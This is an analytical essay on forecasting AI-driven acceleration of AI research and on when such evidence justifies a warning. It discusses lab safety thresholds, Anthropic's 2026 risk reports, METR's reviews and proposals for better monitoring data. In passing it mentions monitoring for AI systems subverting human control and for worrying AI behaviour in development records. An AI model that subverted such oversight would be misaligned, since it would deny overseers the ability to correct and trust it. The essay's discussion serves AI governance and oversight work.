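The AI Futures Project made a larger revision. All of its authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change.

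How much Lifland and colleagues should revise their forecast depends on how far they trusted their earlier model. It gave a 4% probability to a speed-up of 1.7 or more. That is odds of 1 to 24, so evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 24 to raise the probability to 50%. METR's assessment may not be that strong, since the low end of its range implies an AI speed-up of only about 1.2. However, the model behind the 4% could itself be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason its forecast had missed and reached no firm conclusion.

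### What a track record can and cannot teach

A surprise is evidence about the forecaster as well as about the world. If events that a forecaster rates at 4% happen 20% of the time, they are five times as likely as the forecaster thinks. That is a reason to widen the forecaster's ranges, but it doesn't show which way to shift them, because Greenblatt expected too much in 2025 and too little in 2026.

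The surprises about the pace in 2026 also count as little more than one test, because Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project forecast closely related quantities and both forecasts are judged against the same METR estimate for the same company. If the true speed-up was 1.2, Greenblatt was right, and the AI Futures Project's low probability for 1.7 was reasonable too. In that case, giving more weight to whoever came closest to METR's estimate would favor forecasters who made the same error.

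Anthropic had come closer than either. Mowshowitz notes that its system card for Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. He takes the general surprise as a sign that forecasters had given too little weight to what people inside the companies were telling them. The criticism is fair, but METR's estimate relied on Anthropic's data, so it does not independently confirm Anthropic's estimate.

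A good forecasting record on one measure may not carry over to another. Naam found that AI 2027 far overestimated the length of the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, but by METR's figures, Anthropic's AI speed-up is ahead of what the same scenario predicted. A forecaster could deserve a lot of weight on benchmark trends and very little on how useful AI is at work. Superforecasters earned their reputation in forecasting tournaments, and whether their skill extends to predicting a threefold acceleration of AI progress will remain unknown until the question closes.

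Long-range forecasts resolve too late to help with an early warning. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could largely automate AI research within about four years, and a 50% chance within eight. Even after those dates pass, one outcome will not show whether 25% was a good estimate. Forecasters could build a more useful record by predicting the next scores on several companies' capability indices and the results of new trials every three months. They would need to publish probabilities for a range of outcomes, and someone outside the companies would have to verify the scores and results.

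## Deciding when the evidence justifies a warning

A probability is not enough to tell a forecaster whether to issue a warning. The decision also depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a miss. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the avoidable loss if a real acceleration comes without a warning, and *p* the probability of an acceleration. Then

expected cost of warning = (1 − *p*) × *F*

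expected cost of staying silent = *p* × *M*

Warning costs less than silence when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is justified once the probability of an acceleration reaches 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A forecaster can therefore think an acceleration unlikely and still be right to warn. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to estimate how bad a catastrophe would be in absolute terms. People who think a miss is 4 times as bad would set the threshold at 20%, while those who think it is 19 times as bad would set it at 5%.

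### Waiting for better evidence

*M* covers only the loss that a warning could prevent, so it shrinks as time runs out. If a signal arrives so late that a warning would prevent only half as much loss, *M* falls from 9*F* to 4.5*F* and the threshold for issuing a warning rises from 10% to 18%, even though the danger is as great as before.

Forecasters can also wait for firmer evidence before they decide. Suppose that evidence would be conclusive, but waiting for it would forfeit a share *d* of the avoidable loss. The expected cost of waiting is then *p* × *d* × *M*, and warning at once is better only if

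*p* > *F* / (*F* + *d* × *M*)

With 18 months to prepare and a six-month wait, *d* is about a third. If *M* is 9*F*, the threshold for warning at once is 25%. It would be 14% if the wait used up two-thirds of the time. Real evidence is rarely conclusive, which makes waiting less attractive, so the true threshold in the six-month example is between 10% and 25%.

### Graded alerts and repeated false alarms

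A single threshold is too crude when some possible responses are much more burdensome than others. Each alert level can have its own threshold, based on the burden and benefit its response adds to those of the level below. The figures in the table are invented.

| Alert | Example of a response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Warn above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Companies report internal capability scores to governments in confidence | 1 | 19 | 5% |
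| Alert | Outside evaluators test models before companies use them for research | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Emergency | Companies pause their largest training runs | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The earlier invented example with four signals gave a probability of 39%, or anywhere from 29% to 63% depending on how strongly the signals' errors were correlated. That whole range is above the thresholds for a notice and an alert, so a government could issue either one without knowing how strong the correlation is. It would need a much better estimate before it declared an emergency.

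Frequent false alarms also make people stop responding to warnings. Suppose *M* is 9*F* and each false alarm leads a fifth of its recipients to ignore the next warning, which has an even chance of being real. The expected extra loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 9*F*, or 0.9*F*. This raises the total loss from each false alarm to 1.9*F* and the threshold for warning from 10% to about 17%. Forecasters can limit this damage by publishing the probability with the warning. Even if the probabilities are perfect, warnings issued at exactly 10% will be wrong nine times out of ten, and recipients who expect this have less reason to lose trust.

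### Tornado warnings in the United States

The US National Weather Service has made this trade-off for decades. It issues a tornado watch when conditions over a wide area favour tornadoes, and a warning for a smaller area when radar or an observer indicates one. In the years before 2012, about three-quarters of its tornado warnings were false alarms. Forecasters must therefore have issued some warnings when the probability of a tornado was about 25% or less. If they warned only when they expected a warning to do less harm than silence, they were treating a miss as at least three times as bad as a false alarm.

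*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examines warnings from 1986 to 2016. Until about 2006, the share of tornadoes warned of in advance rose, while the share of warnings that were false alarms slowly fell. In 2012 the service shortened the standard duration of its warnings and apparently emphasized avoiding false alarms more. False alarms became less common, but the service also missed more tornadoes and gave less lead time. Brooks and Correia attribute this to a change in the threshold for issuing a warning, which forecasters can move without getting better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones.

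False alarms also seem to have led to more deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the country. It estimated that a similar tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people where false alarms had been more common by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between places). False alarms and lead time had about equally large effects, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties just by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse.

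Tornado forecasters issue a few thousand warnings a year and usually learn within the hour whether each was right. Nobody will have such a record for accelerations in AI research, so estimates of how likely one is, and how harmful a false alarm or missed warning would be, will depend far more on judgement. A low threshold for warning is also easier to defend when the response is a small burden, such as sheltering from a tornado for half an hour or confidential reporting by AI companies, than when it is a pause in training.

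### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic set a threshold for accelerated AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. As Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains, the company can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other concerns the pace of progress, and has several conditions:

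- Anthropic observes or expects a year of progress to match two years at the baseline pace.
- The baseline is both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- A continuation of the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

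An earlier version of Anthropic's definition used the progress of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers had found it unclear, and the current version took effect in July.

METR separately assessed Anthropic's pace as about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra, who summarised the baseline as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, concluded from this that the company had already crossed the threshold. But if METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration is right, the current pace is only about 1.7 times what it would have been without AI. On a strict reading, the same evidence therefore meets the threshold against one part of the baseline, the earlier pace, but not against the other, the pace without AI.

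Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. Zinner describes plans to record all critical development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. The company also plans to do security research, assess its models' alignment in more depth and improve internal testing of its safeguards. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Because Anthropic would not have to stop, a false alarm would take some money and staff time but would not damage its market position. Under the cost rule, the measures it plans should have a low evidence threshold.

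Policy on the pace of research was still unfinished. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap set that date for a new framework. If a warning comes before anyone has agreed on a response, people have to spend some of the lead time drafting one.

### From August to November 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic gave METR a less redacted private version. The table combines Zinner's and Brinsa's accounts of how the company's position changed over the next three months.

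| Date | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | AI made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | Central estimate just below 2, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" |
| 26 October | Securities filing | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
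| 2 November | Amended filing | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic did not consider that this model met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | Anthropic had met the threshold, judging by expected progress |

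The public version of the August report was consistent with the private one and included a caution, since SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The 1.5% difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any measure of the company's pace.

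Anthropic had a reasonable case for its wording. The company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and the 1.97 figure came from a single indicator. It was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July, and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also credits the company with disclosing a lot of information that it did not have to.

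However, deciding whether to warn is different from deciding whether Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. Someone who thinks it probably had not may still put the probability at 30% or 40%, well above the 10% or 20% that might justify a warning. Anthropic's policy gives no probability at which the threshold counts as met, so the company could reasonably report its best guess. But an early-warning system would have needed the probability that this guess was wrong.

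The public also learned of this late, as METR's judgement about 15 July appeared on 5 November, 113 days afterwards. If the pace had doubled, those 113 days would have brought more than seven months' worth of progress at the old rate.

### Whether expectations should count

Anthropic based its November decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The decision is consistent with the previous day's system card, which was about one model. It also follows from the policy, under which either an observed or an expected doubling is enough.

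The argument for warning before a doubling is observed is strong, because a company that waits for proof will usually be too late to prepare. Anthropic wrote in its filing that much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators, and it had already admitted to recognising an earlier acceleration only in retrospect. In May, after reviewing the February risk report, METR had recommended that the company report evidence that was more of a leading indicator.

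However, outsiders cannot check Anthropic's expectation. Zinner notes that the company did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic had also redacted the forecasts that it showed METR. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the warning reached mainly people who read securities filings. Companies preparing to sell shares have a legal reason to disclose possible risks generously, which makes the filing harder to read as purely a judgement about safety.

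Anthropic could act early and still let others check its forecasts. Before each decision, it could give an outside evaluator a dated forecast, such as the range it expects for its capability index in six months. The evaluator could publish the forecast and the result once the forecast was no longer sensitive. After a few rounds, readers would know whether the company's expectations tend to be too high or too low.

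### What to settle in advance

METR and Anthropic could argue about the 1.97 figure partly because several choices were still open when the results came in. The measure needs a fixed set of benchmarks, a rule for adding new ones, a rule for dating models and fixed dates for the baseline. Otherwise, someone could choose 2018 to 2024, March 2024 to October 2025 or an imagined present without AI as the baseline after seeing which result each one gives.

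Forecasters also need a rule for conflicting sources. Suppose three indicators have independent errors. Each detects a real acceleration 70% of the time and gives a false signal 20% of the time when there is none. The table compares three rules, assuming a 20% prior probability of an acceleration, with expected costs as multiples of *F*.

| Warn when | Real accelerations caught | False alarms when there is none | Expected cost if *M* is 9*F* | Expected cost if *M* is 3*F* |
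|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any indicator signals | 97% | 49% | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| At least two signal | 78% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| All three signal | 34% | 1% | 1.19 | 0.40 |

Waiting until all the signals agree misses two-thirds of real accelerations, so it is by far the worst rule when misses are very harmful. Requiring two signals is by far the best rule when a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm. Staff surveys and code output share a bias, so they should not count as two separate signals.

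It matters who judges the evidence, because a company bears most of the loss from slowing its own research, while much of the harm from a missed warning would fall on everyone else. If a company bore all of *F* but only a tenth of *M*, its threshold for warning would be 53% when the public's was 10%. Even an honest company could then warn too late by the public's standards.

Outside checks on Anthropic have had different terms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a trust with powers over the company's governance could demand an outside audit of risk reports but had not done so. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR had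 much more data for the review of automated research and could point out important redactions.

Readers then know where evidence is missing, but they still cannot weigh it. A better rule would name in advance someone outside the company, such as a government office, who may always see the full version. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should subpoena METR's unredacted report. This could work once, but a standing arrangement would be faster and not depend on a political dispute each time.

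### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other leading companies set different thresholds. The table uses OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

| Company | Pace that meets the threshold | Baseline | Alternative based on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice as fast, observed or expected | Fastest extended progress without AI, and expected pace without it | A model that could replace all its researchers |
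| OpenAI, "Critical" level | Five times as fast, sustained for several months | 2024 | A superhuman AI research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | A substantial acceleration, with no number | Historical rates | A model that could replace any team of AI researchers at Google at similar cost |

OpenAI treats an automated research scientist as a leading indicator and a faster pace of progress as a lagging one. To meet the lagging indicator, a new generation of models, such as the step from o1 to o3, would have to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI also has a lower "High" level, for models that help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. This level concerns research labour and doesn't require any particular change in pace.

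A company progressing three times as fast because of AI could be well past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's "Critical" one, so public statements that a company has or has not crossed "the threshold" are not comparable. Google DeepMind's threshold is the hardest for outsiders to check because it has no number, though a February 2025 version gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress as an example. FutureSearch reports that Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's levels as not reached. It estimates a roughly 30% chance of a reported crossing by late 2027. A common minimum definition would let governments compare the companies, even if each kept its own stricter rules.

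### Proposals for better data

Forecasters depend on what companies choose to publish. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, considers risk reports valuable for transparency but notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Toner and colleagues pointed out in January 2026 that the first transparency laws for advanced AI did not focus on the automation of AI research.

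Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor these figures and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Embedded evaluators can see a change months before a model's release, and using several organisations reduces reliance on METR. But only the share of research that AI performs bears directly on automation, and none of the three measures the pace of progress.

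*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making some of this compulsory for leading developers, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would create lead time directly, because evaluators could examine the model before it sped up research. It would also slow development every time, whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous.

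Chan and colleagues consider capability tests, staff surveys, headcount and the division of computing power relatively easy for companies to track. Recording how researchers spend their time takes more effort, and randomised trials take much more. For confidential reports to governments, they favour data on computing power, the capital share of research spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and cases where AI subverts human control. They also propose that outside organisations design standard surveys. This would make companies' results easier to compare but would not stop staff from overestimating how much AI helps them.

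The need for secrecy is a more serious objection, because publishing the evidence could cause some of the acceleration it is meant to reveal. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions in METR's assessment. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Confidential reporting avoids most of this conflict, since a government can learn that a company's pace has doubled without publishing how. Industry-wide totals give companies more protection but can hide an acceleration at one of them. If one of four equally large companies doubles its pace and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 25%.

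Companies may also learn to game a measure once it has consequences. Suppose regulators step in when a company's index rises twice as fast as before. The company could drop the benchmarks on which it is improving fastest, date its models from public release instead of first internal use, or delay testing a model until after a reporting deadline. Evaluators can prevent some of this by keeping their own hidden tasks and dating models from internal records. Several measures are harder to manipulate than one, particularly if different people hold the data. For example, a company could try to look less automated by relabeling its agents' computing power as experiments, but its researchers' time records would still show that they had stopped writing code.
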